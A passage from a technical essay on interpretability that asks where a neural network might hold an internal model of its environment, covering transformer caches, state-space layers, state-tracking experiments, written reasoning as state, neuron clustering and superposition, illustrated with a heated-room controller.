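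ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²,

where δ is the difference that the context makes to the attention output. ΔW is always a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind.

Dherin and colleagues stress that the network never computes ΔW. ΔW also depends on a, and therefore on the token where it is evaluated, so one context corresponds to many different weight changes. (*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and blocks.) The information is still in the cache, and the equivalence describes its effect. But the equivalence is a useful warning, because if the prompt includes the fact that the heat loss alternates between 3 and 1, part of the rule is in the context too. Control engineers meet the same ambiguity when they treat an unknown constant in a system's equations as an extra state variable that doesn't change.

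### Tokens, residual vectors and the cache

With the weights fixed, the token history determines the cache, since anyone can run the network over the same tokens and get the same keys and values. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs matched exactly. Keys and values are also fixed functions of the residual vector at the same layer and position, so the residual vectors of all layers determine the cache as well. (Some layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and there one also needs to know the token's place in the window to reconstruct its key.)

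Qasim and colleagues claim that one stored residual vector per token can serve every layer. For Gemma 3-4B, this would replace 69,632 cached numbers per token with 2,560. However, only a vector from the very bottom of the network can do this. A vector from layer 20 can be used to compute the keys and values of layer 20 and above, but processing the next token also requires those of the lower layers. Storing a vector from each of the 34 layers would take 87,040 numbers per token, more than the cache itself. The bottom vector merely identifies the token, so storing it amounts to storing the text and recomputing everything else.

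The token history and the cache carry the same information, so either could serve as the state. The cache suits the subspace criterion better because a list of tokens has no directions in which to look for a subspace. Experimenters can also edit a value stored in the cache without changing the tokens, and the network's next output then depends on the edited cache.

### A state that grows

Consider a model with 32 layers and, in each layer, 8 heads that store keys and values of 128 numbers each. For every token, the cache grows by

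2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. After 1,000 tokens the state has about 65.5 million coordinates. The tokens themselves supply very little of this. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, so nearly all points in this huge space are caches that no text could produce.

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with an older kind of network, the recurrent neural network (RNN). An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a state of fixed size. A transformer does the same, but its state is a matrix that gains a row at every step while the earlier rows stay unchanged.

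This growth is awkward for the subspace criterion because the state lies in a larger space after 1,001 tokens than after 1,000, so no subspace of the smaller space can map into itself. Padding the cache with zeros up to some maximum length would keep the space the same size, but each step would write to a different block, so the update rule would change with the step number.

It helps to choose a read-out r, a function that maps a cache of any length to a fixed number of coordinates and plays the role of the controller projection γ. We can then ask, as Wonham did for γ, whether two on-target states with the same read-out always lead to the same next read-out.

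The room example shows how much depends on this choice. Its controller could store every error in a list and compute z only when needed, by summing the list. With a loss of 2 degrees, the first four errors are 0, 2, 0 and 0. Their sum is 2, and further zeros don't change it. If the outdoor temperature then drops and the loss rises to 3, the next errors are 1 and 0. The sum is now 3, which matches the new loss, although 3 appears nowhere in the list. While the error is zero, the stored list keeps growing, but its sum follows the rule "next z = z".

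The average of the list fails the test because its next value depends on the length of the list as well as on its present value. In constant weather, it falls from 2/3 after three entries to 1/2 after four and 2/5 after five. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends equally to all entries returns their average, and the network would have to multiply by the number of entries to recover z. An analyst who read only that head's output would see a number that changes while the weather stays constant, and might conclude that nothing in the network behaves like the weather.

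A program can also stop the cache from growing by discarding entries. Oren and colleagues removed the token that received the least attention at each step, and compared the results with those of models that kept all 4,096 tokens. On a test of predicting the text of books, keeping 512 tokens raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by no more than 0.4. On questions about scientific papers, the models needed half the cache to come within one point of the full score. When GPT-4 compared stories, those written by models keeping 256 tokens lost to the full model's in 47 per cent of cases, and those written by models keeping 1,024 lost in 6 per cent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but in general the smallest sufficient state depends on what the network has to retrieve later, so a transformer's effective state may have no single size.

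### Networks with a state of fixed size

Recurrent and state-space networks avoid the problem of growth. A state-space layer updates its state by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i,

where x_i is the layer's input at step i. If A and B are constant, as in the early design S4, this is the linear controller's equation in discrete time, with A in place of G. The analyst can look for invariant subspaces of A directly, although the state of the whole network still consists of the states of all its layers. In the later design Mamba, the matrices depend on the input. They settle down only if the input does.

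Modelling a constant disturbance requires a direction in which the state neither grows nor fades, and so an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that memory in a stable linear layer decays as k^(m−1)ρ^k over k steps, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A and m measures how far the corresponding directions feed into each other. With ρ = 0.999 and m = 1, a stored value shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size after 1,000 steps. Such a layer could approximate an integrator well on a short task but would fail on a long one.

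The alternating heat loss needs an eigenvalue of −1. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design, stores a matrix S of fixed size and updates it by

S_t = α(I − βkkᵀ)S_(t−1) + βkvᵀ,

where the key k, the value v and the numbers α and β all depend on the input. Take α = 1, a key of length one and a single stored number s under that key. The rule becomes "next s = (1 − β)s + βv". With β = 2 and v = 2, s runs 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, which is the sequence of heat losses from the room. If the designer restricts β to at most 1, s moves towards 2 and stays there. So a small decision about the architecture can determine whether one layer is able to hold a particular internal model while its input is constant.

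The restriction on β doesn't settle what the whole network can do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) contains a construction in which a network with the restricted β distinguishes even from odd counts by exploiting numerical rounding.

A fixed-size state does not guarantee good tracking either. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, such circuits cannot track five objects through repeated rearrangements. In their experiments, a simple recurrent network learned this task with one layer, while S4, Mamba's layer and transformers did not learn it with any fixed number of layers. Designs have improved since, but it is still worth checking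 what a vector labelled "state" holds.

### How language models keep track of a changing world

In state-tracking experiments, researchers give a network a series of changes and prompt it for the result. These experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a transformer carries a value forward from step to step or computes it from the earlier changes when the value is needed.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After every permutation, the model had to output the current arrangement. They used probes and patching to see how it did so. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, here the arrangement, from the activations at one layer. Patching copies activations from one run into another. They changed the first permutation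 in a sequence, which changes the final answer, and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer to see whether the original answer came back.

The models matched an "associative" scheme, in which each layer combines neighbouring groups of permutations into one. The first layer covers two permutations, the next four, then eight, so seven layers are enough for 100. Updating the arrangement one permutation at a time would instead take one layer per permutation. Some models used a variant that first determined whether the total number of swaps was even or odd. In those trained on three objects, the six possible arrangements formed a triangular prism in activation space, with one direction for even or odd and a plane for the remaining information. Models trained on the same data in a different order could learn different mechanisms. Li and colleagues found no sign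 of step-by-step simulation, though they caution that the patterns they observed are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms they describe.

A read-out near the top of the network would pass the test for an internal model, because the correct arrangement is present there at every position and changes from one position to the next exactly as the rule requires. But the network computes each arrangement from the permutations themselves, not from the previous arrangement. Its middle layers hold the combined effect of a run of permutations, which turns an earlier arrangement into a later one. If an experimenter altered the final layer's output at position 50, the answer at position 51 would not change, because no later position uses that output.

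Models trained on ordinary text seem to compute even less in advance. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models a description of seven boxes and their contents, instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the beginning of a sentence about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, they probed the last token before the answer. Probes for which box held each mentioned object were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Probes for whether an object was in the box the sentence was about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Information about that box's contents did not build up step by step through the layers either. The model apparently gathers the relevant information from the text once it is clear which box matters.

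A linear probe at one token can miss information stored elsewhere or in another form, so the model could still be keeping a running record of what each box holds. The model's mistakes make this less likely. Tang and colleagues found that when told to remove an object, the model marks that object's own token, mostly regardless of which box the instruction names. They predicted that if the hat was in Box 3, the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0" would make the model wrongly omit the hat from Box 3's contents. CodeLlama-13B did so in 84 per cent of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. They suspect that their results differ from those of the permutation experiments because the sentences in their task name each object, so the model can look the object up instead of tracking it.

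The StateBench tests in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* show how well each approach works on sequences longer than those used in training. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000.

| Kind of assignment | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
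| Set once (x = 4) | Learn it, but fail on much longer sequences | Correct up to 64,000 |
| Overwrite with a new value | Learn it, but fail on much longer sequences | Correct up to 64,000 |
| Add to the old value (x = x + 5) | Fail beyond the training lengths | Correct up to 64,000 |
| Swap two variables | Do not fully learn it even at the training lengths | Learns it; the version with β up to 2 extends to about 10 times the training length |

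The permutation experiments used shorter sequences and gave the models the correct arrangement after every step as a training signal, which may explain why transformers succeeded there but failed on swaps.

Larger scale moves the limit but does not remove it. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two kinds of assignment, but on the last two they fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. A read-out can therefore behave like the environment over a short episode and stop doing so later in the same run, so any claim to have found an internal model needs to state the length over which it holds.

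### Written reasoning and notes

In a transformer, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what higher layers computed. In a network with 32 layers, a value can therefore be updated at most about 32 times before it reaches the top. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the text, when the network emits a token and then takes it as input.

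This makes written reasoning part of the computation, not just a commentary on it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a reasoning model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The person has to write down anything they want to use later. Levy and colleagues regard the tokens as the only thing that persists between cycles, since the network could recompute everything in the cache from them.

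In the room example, a model might read the number it wrote an hour ago, such as "z = 2", add the new error and write the result. The latest number would then be a read-out of constant size that behaves as the integrator does. The text need not show the stored value directly. Levy and colleagues describe a procedure that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 on reading. It works just as well, but anyone who reads the text literally will get the wrong value. This encoding doesn't matter for the internal model principle, because it only changes the coordinates in which the controller stores its value.

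More seriously, the model may not use the number at all. It could instead add up the errors, which are still in the context. Editing the note would show which it does. If someone changes the 2 to a 5 and the model then supplies 3 degrees more heat, it is using the written number, but if the heat stays the same, it is adding up the errors.

The analyst chooses whether to count such text as part of the controller, and that choice affects whether the search finds an internal model. Suppose a controller has no memory of its own but uses a notebook. Each hour it reads the number z from the page, supplies z + 1.5e, and writes down z + e. If the notebook counts as part of the controller, this is the integrator from the first section. Otherwise, the controller has no state and no internal model, and Schumacher's exception for controllers with independent observations applies.

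A reasonable rule is to count as state anything that only the controller writes and that it can read later. Reasoning that stays in the context qualifies. If the program deletes the reasoning after each reply, the reasoning can carry a value from token to token within the hour but not from one hour to the next, so it is part of the fast loop's state only. A file of notes qualifies as long as nobody else edits it. If people or other programs write to the file, it is also an input, and the controller may keep receiving new information through it while the error is zero. The error feedback condition then fails for the same reason it would if the controller could observe the weather directly.

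## Searching for the model among groups of neurons

Once an analyst has decided what belongs to the state, the most literal place to look for an internal model is a group of neurons that interact mainly with one another, as the integrator in a factory controller may sit on its own circuit board. Nobody could check every possible group, since even 100 neurons form about 10³⁰ of them. But if the network divided into a dozen nearly separate groups, the analyst could cut the inputs to each and see whether any of them keeps behaving like the environment. Most research on such groups concerns small image classifiers, and researchers have only recently tried similar methods on language models.

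### Cutting a network into clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) first turns the network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a point, and an edge joins each pair of connected neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so the graph records how strongly two neurons are coupled but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. The graph also omits the direction of each connection and the constant (bias) that the network adds at each neuron. For a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, each point stands for the output of one filter. The method needs only the network's weights, not data.

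Clusterability is how well such a graph divides into groups with strong edges inside them and weak edges between them. The score for a division into k groups X₁, …, X_k is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

Here W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X. The volume vol(X) adds up the weights of all edges attached to each neuron in X, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

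For example, suppose neurons a and b are in one layer and c and d are in the next. The edges a–c and b–d have weight 4, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 1. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, the edges leaving each group have a total weight of 2 and each group has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping the neurons by layer instead gives an n-cut of 2, because every edge then crosses between groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leads out of it, which is 20 per cent for the first grouping.

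Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Each neuron gets a number, and an operation subtracts from it the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. The algorithm looks for patterns in which this operation multiplies every number by the same small factor. These patterns change little across strong edges. In the example, +1 for a and c and −1 for b and d is such a pattern. The weighted average around a is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.4, and the factor is also 0.4 for the other neurons. The pattern with +1 everywhere has the factor 0 and doesn't separate anything. The algorithm takes the k patterns with the smallest factors, uses them as k coordinates for each neuron, and groups neurons that lie close together.

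A network may have a low n-cut only because a layer has a few large weights and many small ones. To check for this, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer and cluster the shuffled network. In the example, there are six ways to place two 4s and two 1s. Two allow an n-cut of 0.4, and the lowest n-cut for the other four is about 1.1, so the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their sizes. Filan and colleagues call a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

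### How separate the clusters are

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, reported results for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, here used as complete networks) with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to classify small pictures of digits (the MNIST dataset), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or objects and animals (CIFAR-10). During the last part of training, the researchers pruned the networks by setting 90 per cent of the weights to zero. They then divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled versions.

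All ten networks trained on clothes and seven of the ten trained on digits had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, meaning they were more clusterable. Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 did, and five were less clusterable than all their shuffles. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the CIFAR-10 count to nine of ten. But the paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The average n-cut for digits without dropout was 2.00, against 2.04 for the shuffles. With four clusters, half of the edge weight attached to a typical cluster led out of it.

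Filan and colleagues later used 12 clusters and more kinds of network. If the edges were unrelated to the clusters, the n-cut would be about 11. The table gives averages over five networks, except for ResNet-50, a large image classifier that other researchers had trained.

| Network and training | n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
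| MLP, digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, digits, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (larger CNN), CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 | one network, p = 0.01 |

Small choices in training can reverse the result. An L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of a network's weights, leaves a few strong connections. Shuffling these connections makes the network much easier to divide into clusters than it was as trained. ResNet-50 has a low n-cut, which suggests separate clusters, but shuffling its weights hardly changes that value, so most of the apparent separation must come from the architecture and the sizes of the weights.

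Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters correspond to separate computations by placing two digits side by side and training networks to report their sum modulo 10, a task that lets a network process the halves separately. The pruned networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for shuffled versions of the same networks (lower means more clusterable). The difference was much smaller (8.92 against 9.04) when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. This supports the idea that parallel computations produce clusters. A second test is evidence against it, since networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were less clusterable than those trained on lines alone.

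The results on random data are a bigger problem for anyone looking for an internal model. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorised the labels, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, averaging 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles. No process connects random images to random labels, so these networks became clusterable without any outside dynamics to model.

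### Grouping neurons by what they do

Weights are only a rough guide to activity. A strong connection from a neuron that is always inactive has no effect, and two neurons with no connection between them may behave identically. Earlier work had therefore already grouped neurons by their activity. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) described each hidden unit by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs, then arranged the units in a tree, which avoided having to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

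Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) showed in *Clustering units in neural networks* that correlations with inputs and correlations with outputs can support different groupings. They call two units similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they have similar effects on the output or the training loss. Upstream similarity can be the covariance of two units' activity over a dataset, or the similarity of their responses to small changes in the input. For downstream similarity, they use either the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the units or the second derivatives of the loss.

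To find clusters in a table of similarities, they maximise the modularity score Q of Girvan and Newman. If all the similarities between different units add up to one, then

Q = Σ (share of similarity inside the cluster − (share attached to its units)²),

where the sum runs over the clusters. The squared term is the share that would fall inside the cluster by chance, so putting all units into one cluster gives Q = 0.

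In a hypothetical building controller with four units, units 1 and 2 respond to temperature, and units 3 and 4 respond to humidity. Units 1 and 3 drive the heater, and units 2 and 4 drive a fan. If similarity is measured upstream, by what the units respond to, unit 1 resembles unit 2 and unit 3 resembles unit 4. The clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} each contain half of the total similarity and have half of it attached to their units, so Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2. The clusters {1, 3} and {2, 4} contain none of the similarity, so they score −1/2. The two scores swap if similarity is measured downstream, by what the units drive, even though both measurements are correct and the controller is the same.

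Lange and colleagues trained 270 small MLPs on digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached 80 per cent accuracy. Upstream measures largely agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. An internal model has to fit both the upstream and downstream descriptions, since errors must update it and its value must influence the control action. A cluster found with only one kind of measure is therefore weak evidence of an internal model.

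They had also expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Instead, Q rose sharply because dropout made units within a cluster behave almost like copies of one another. They suggest this may also explain the effect of dropout on the clusters that Filan and colleagues found in the weights. If so, a high score partly measures redundancy, which complicates the search because an experimenter who removes one copy of an integrator may see no damage.

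### Removing clusters and masking weights

If a cluster performs a job that the rest of the network needs, removing it should do more harm than removing a random group of neurons. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran such lesion tests on image classifiers. They clustered the neurons by weights or by correlated activity, then switched off the part of each cluster that lay in one layer and measured the loss of accuracy. They repeated this with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

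Unusually many clusters ranked near the top of these comparisons, but the typical cluster was often unremarkable. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, disabling a cluster found from the weights of the whole network did about half as much damage, on average, as disabling a random group, even though more clusters were highly damaging than expected by chance. In VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, disabling the typical cluster did more damage than disabling a random group.

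Hod and colleagues also tested whether the neurons in a cluster belong together. A single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, so the neurons in a cluster seemed to detect related properties of images. But removing a cluster did not generally harm performance on particular image classes more selectively than removing random neurons did. They recommend their method for choosing which groups to study more closely, because it doesn't identify what a group does or how it relates to other groups. The removal results call for the same caution as those from the two-unit controller, where removing the output unit did more damage than removing the integrator.

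In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue for grouping weights rather than neurons. Two functions can share a neuron but use different weights to reach it, so the neuron may do little more than pass signals along. They start with a function and search for the weights that perform it. They leave the trained weights unchanged and give each one a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. They then repeatedly draw a set of weights to keep, measure performance on the chosen function, and adjust the probabilities. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight that the function doesn't need. At the end, they keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half.

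The mask keeps or removes whole weights without rescaling them, which limits how far it can change what the network computes. But mask training searches a huge number of subnetworks, so it might still find one that can do the task even though the full network does it another way. Csordás and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, removing everything it kept, and test what the remaining weights can still do.

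In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, on separate outputs. In feedforward networks, the mask for a + b gave 100 per cent accuracy on that sum and 1 per cent, which is chance, on the other. With the mask inverted, accuracy was 20 per cent on a + b and 94 per cent on c + d. The division was even cleaner in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, where the inverted mask gave 2 and 100 per cent. The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a network to learn to send different inputs through one shared adder.

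By analogy, a network that controls two rooms might learn an integrator for each, even if one would be enough. It would then have the copies that robust regulation requires, although for an unrelated reason. Networks trained to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs did separate the two operations to some extent, mostly in the hidden layers. So what the networks shared depended more on whether the inputs and outputs were the same than on whether the function was.

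Masks can also show whether a network applies one general rule or handles different cases separately. Csordás and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. They then trained masks on a subset of the data in which "jump" appeared only by itself but other verbs appeared in combinations. If the networks had used a general rule for "twice", the masks would have kept it, because the other verbs required it. But performance on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump move.

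The same test could be useful in the heated room. An integrator follows one rule whether the heat loss is 2 degrees or 7. If an experimenter trained a mask on mild weather and the controller then failed in the cold, this would suggest that the network contains a collection of learned responses rather than a single rule. Even a successful mask would identify only the weights that contain the rule, and the experimenter would still have to find the activations that hold the value.

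### Neuron groups and circuits in language models

A graph of fixed weights does not represent a transformer well, because part of the graph changes with every input. Attention sets the strength of the connection between two token positions according to the text. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied only the neurons in the MLP layers of an image transformer and of the language model Mistral 7B. For each kind of text, they ranked the neurons by their activity on it relative to a broad baseline, then removed those most specific to it until accuracy on that text fell by a fifth. On average, they had to remove 3.4 per cent of the neurons.

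Scores on related subjects often fell together. Removing the neurons selected for medical research papers also lowered scores on exam questions in anatomy and clinical knowledge. But removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 per cent of its original value, a larger drop than removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves, which reduced it to 78 per cent. The pattern of overlap between subjects was also broadly similar in networks with random weights, so part of it existed before training, although training changed the sizes of the overlaps.

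Other researchers have studied circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The components are usually whole attention heads and MLP blocks. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compares the circuits for 64 arithmetic subtasks that differ in the number of digits in each operand. At one similarity threshold, the circuits fall into about five families, including one for operands of equal length. Any two subtasks share some components but have different circuits.

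*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for every prompt and groups the circuits into families. It thus sorts prompts by the parts of the network they use, whereas the earlier procedure divided the network into parts. At its finest level, the method also records the directions through which components communicate, and this record is closer to the subspace criterion than a list of heads is.

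A circuit found on one set of prompts may not be the one that the model uses on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of task variants in which neither variant's circuit works for the other. Three of these pairs, in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, involve the same kind of sentence-completion task with either people's names or letters in their place. If an internal model in a language model depended this much on wording, a group of heads that tracked "the outdoor temperature" might play no part when the prompt called it "variable T". A search would then have to vary how the prompts are worded as well as the weather they describe.

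### Training networks to form modules

Filan and colleagues tried two methods of making networks divide more neatly into groups of neurons. The first penalizes large factors from spectral clustering, since small factors mean that the graph is easy to divide. In small pruned MLPs, this lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51 and test accuracy from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. Before training, the second method randomly assigns each hidden neuron to one of ten groups, strengthens the connections within groups and weakens those between them. Pruned MLPs trained on digits from this starting point had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. Neither method had succeeded on CNNs when they wrote.

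The experimenters chose the random groups before the network had seen any data, yet the network still ended up with strong clusters and worked as well as before. A low n-cut can therefore result from how training began.

Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the output of an ordinary network nor the usual penalties on its weights, so nothing in ordinary training places neurons that work together near one another. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) adds a constraint borrowed from brains, where long connections take more resources. The method gives every neuron a position in space, penalises long connections more than short ones, and exchanges neurons during training when this shortens the connections.

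*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies this penalty to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards to choose actions, and adds methods for extracting modules and working out what they do. An agent acts on an environment and receives new observations, so it resembles a controller much more than an image classifier does. Its modules would be natural places to test for an internal model, but a module can have a clear function in decision-making without reproducing the environment's dynamics.

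In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha, Cope and Schoots found pretrained models "highly unclusterable". They added an "enmeshment loss" that favours non-interacting clusters. On CIFAR-10, the resulting clusters learned different and smaller circuits for the image labels. Golechha and four co-authors continued this approach in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), aiming to train networks that learn simpler functions.

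*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that certain kinds of noise in training, or equivalent penalties without noise, also lead networks to modular solutions when the problem is modular. With little training data, these networks generalised far better to unfamiliar inputs than fully connected ones. The requirement that the problem be modular matters for control, because a good regulator may have to use its model of the disturbance at every step, and training would then do little to isolate that model.

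All these methods change the network under study. They could help someone build a controller whose internal model is easy to find, but finding that model would not show whether an ordinarily trained network has one, or where it is.

### Why a good cluster can miss the internal model

The controller with two units shows that an internal model doesn't require sparse coupling. The only way to divide this controller separates the two units, and the integrator needs both. Clear clusters can be unreliable even in a larger network. A controller with four units shows that a very clean division can be in the wrong place.

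Suppose the environment produces two oscillating disturbances with frequencies 9 and 11, in radians per second. While the error is zero, the controller's four units follow

a' = 10b − d,  b' = −10a + c,  c' = 10d − b,  d' = −10c + a.

The edges a–b and c–d have weight 10, and the edges a–d and b–c have weight 1. Spectral clustering puts a with b and c with d. Only one eleventh of each cluster's edge weight leads out of it, and the n-cut is 0.18, much better than any in the trained image classifiers. If the connections between the clusters are cut, each cluster oscillates by itself at frequency 10, which is neither of the environment's frequencies.

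Each disturbance's copy is spread across the clusters. Let p = (a + c)/2 and q = (b + d)/2. The equations then give p' = 9q and q' = −9p, an oscillator with frequency 9. The differences (a − c)/2 and (b − d)/2 form an oscillator with frequency 11. Two identical pendulums joined by a weak spring behave similarly, because each pure frequency belongs to a motion of both pendulums together. An analyst who tested only the clusters would conclude that the controller contains two copies of an oscillation that doesn't exist outside it, and would miss the correct copies of both disturbances.

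The error is harder to notice when the frequencies are closer. If they were 9.9 and 10.1, less than 1 per cent of each cluster's edge weight would cross the boundary, and each isolated cluster would still oscillate at 10. Over a short recording, the isolated clusters would almost match the disturbances, but over a longer one they would drift out of step with both.

The n-cut depends on which variables are the units, whereas the subspace criterion does not. If the same controller had p, q and the two differences as its units, the graph would separate perfectly into the two oscillators. Lange and colleagues note that modularity in general depends on how a network's structure lines up with its units.

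A clean cluster also need not contain a model of anything. Most of the clusters in this research come from feedforward image classifiers, which carry no state from one image to the next. Some of these clusters detect useful patterns, but they have no dynamics to compare with those of an environment. Groups of neurons inside a transformer's MLP layer have a similar limitation, because the layer itself keeps no state from one token to the next.

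Clustering is still an easy way to propose boundaries. In a recurrent controller, an analyst could take each cluster, set its outside inputs to zero, and compute which motions persist. A match would be worth testing further, especially if lesions and masks identified the same neurons. If no cluster matched, the analyst could still try combinations of clusters. A standard partition also assigns each neuron to exactly one group, which is a poor fit for superposition, where one neuron can help represent many features.

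## How superposition limits the search for separate parts

The search for an internal model would be simplest in a network where each neuron responded to one property of the input. Language models seem to have few such neurons, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to two opposing pressures. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. But there are more useful features than neurons, so a network that represents the extra features has to let features share neurons. The first pressure is missing in the residual stream, because its basis can be changed without changing the network's output, as in a linear controller.

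The subspace criterion already allows for any choice of basis. Superposition is a harder problem because directions with different functions overlap in every basis.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

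Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_i·W_j)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls to zero as each feature gets a direction of length one. The second is interference, the cost of overlapping directions. In this linear network, it is never worth representing more features than there are dimensions.

The ReLU removes some interference. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5, and b is zero. When only one feature is active, with a positive value, the other two receive negative inputs, which the ReLU sets to zero.

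| Feature values | Readings along the three directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, but it recovers two active features at only half strength. Three equally active features cancel, leaving the network in the same state as when none is active. In the linear theory, different exosystem states had to have different controller states. No linear map from three dimensions to two can keep all states distinct, but the network's map does so if at least one of the three features is always zero.

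Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The more rarely the features were active, the more of them the network stored. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions.

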